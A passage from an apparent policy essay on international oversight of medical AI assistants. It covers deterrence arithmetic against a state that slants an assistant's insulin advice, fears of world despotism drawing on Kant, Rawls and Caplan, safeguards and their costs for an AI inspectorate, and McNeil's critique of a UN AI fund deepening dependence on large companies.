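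If B refuses to back down, the outcome depends on whether other countries join in. Suppose the company earns $100 million a year in A and $1.9 billion in nineteen other member countries, and the slant is worth $300 million to B. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats B and its company as one player.) A ban by A alone would cost $100 million, so the slant would still be profitable. If the other nineteen also suspend the company with probability *p*, the expected cost in millions is 100 + 1,900*p*, which exceeds 300 once *p* is above about 11%. If there is only an even chance that anybody proves the slant in the first place, *p* has to be above about 26%.

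So the threat could deter B even if joint action were fairly unlikely. But patients in nineteen countries would lose an assistant they liked because of a dispute over A's insulin. Their governments would find it much easier to act if a second supplier were ready. And if B were a superpower that could cut off chips to any country that joined the suspension, *p* might be close to zero.

### The fear of a world despotism

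An institution that could suspend a company in twenty countries would be powerful, and one that covered the whole world would be far more powerful. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wanted states to form a league against war, but he preferred separate states to a single power that ruled them all. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a world state would become a "soulless despotism", stamp out the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy. The philosopher John Rawls agreed in 1999 that a world government would be either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil conflict.

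Kant expected a despotic world government to collapse, but modern versions of the argument are more pessimistic, because technology might let a government watch the whole world as closely as one city. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have been hard to sustain partly because people could see richer and freer countries next door. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, and nobody could flee from it. Caplan gave a 5% chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though this is little more than a guess. With AI, the worry is that a body with the sole right to license powerful models could deny them to anyone who might challenge it.

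The agencies that governments have proposed this year could not become a world government, because they would have no army or taxes of their own and states could leave them. That objection has more force against an institution that can overrule unwilling governments, which the case for cross-border institutions seems to need.

A member government can also abuse an international body in a milder way, by using it against its own critics. In 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer whom Australia had accepted as a refugee, after Bahrain had Interpol circulate a notice for him. Interpol's rules should have prevented this, and it withdrew the notice, but he spent more than two months in detention. Similarly, in 2020 Türkiye cited the Task Force's recommendations when it passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend people who ran charities. An AI inspectorate could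 be misused in the same way if its members could read patients' conversations as well as the operator's instructions.

### Limits and what they cost

Members could build limits into an institution to prevent abuse, but each would make it less effective.

An international institution could have a narrow mandate, covering only AI that gives medical advice or allocates care. It would then have no power to license a newspaper's chatbot or rule on a political argument. But an operator could slant AI that the mandate doesn't cover. Inspectors limited to health apps would also miss most of the health conversations in ChatGPT, which take place outside its health section.

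The institution should probably not run any system it inspects, which rules out combining inspection with joint operation. But its inspectors would then know less about the systems than the engineers who built them, and might have to rent computing capacity for their tests from the companies they were testing.

If each decision needed a majority both of the countries that make AI and of those that mainly use it, neither group could turn the institution against the other. In the insulin case, however, B is one of the makers. If there were four makers and three had to agree, B would need only one ally to block a suspension. The essay in IPS Journal recommends a rule from the OECD's anti-bribery reviews, in which members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one". That rule stops a country from vetoing a bad report on itself unless at least one other member joins it.

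Patients, companies and governments would all need a court that could overturn the institution's orders. If an order had no effect during an eighteen-month appeal, diabetics in A would go on hearing false advice. If it took effect at once, a mistaken order could deprive millions of people of a useful service. The judges might reduce both risks by letting an order to correct the advice apply immediately, but an order to suspend the service only after a hearing. B would then also know how long it could refuse to comply.

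An expiry date, like the sunset clause in a national law, is the most direct protection against entrenchment, but it gives opponents a chance to end the institution's powers early. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions against North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council had to renew regularly. The panel had been reporting on suspected arms deals between North Korea and Russia. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. Renewal by majority vote would prevent a single country from blocking it, but powerful countries would be less willing to join.

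An institution with all these limits would be hard to turn into a despotism. It could still do a fair amount for A, whose government wants its help, but much less for patients whose own government was the abuser, since that government could delay, find an ally or leave the institution.

### Aid that deepens dependence

Even a weak institution can concentrate power. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN is already concentrating power by promoting AI for health and development. The UN's experts warn that a handful of companies hold most of the computing power, data and talent. Yet the experts also want AI to spread quickly to clinics, schools and farms in poorer countries, which will need those companies' money and equipment. A country that hires a local firm to build a data centre may still fill it with Nvidia chips,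 rent cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, and run OpenAI's models.

The panel's experts also warn that countries relying on foreign models may get access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Their remedy is a Global AI Fund that the UN would help run. McNeil replies that if the big companies contribute computing capacity, models and training to the fund, poorer countries will become more dependent on those companies. In his view, the panel treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and recommends nothing that would directly redistribute control over it.

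He is right that spreading AI and dispersing power over it are different aims. A clinic that gets a free AI assistant from a fund may find it just as hard to switch suppliers as a clinic that bought one. But he doesn't estimate how much patients would lose if their countries waited for a less concentrated market. Kenya has very few radiologists, so it can't easily refuse a tool that reads X-rays over concerns about its maker.

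The fund could instead pay only for assistants that can run on more than one company's model, with records that stay under the country's control and contracts that the country can end at short notice. Companies hoping for a captive market would then have less reason to donate their models, so the fund would need more money from governments to reach the same number of patients.
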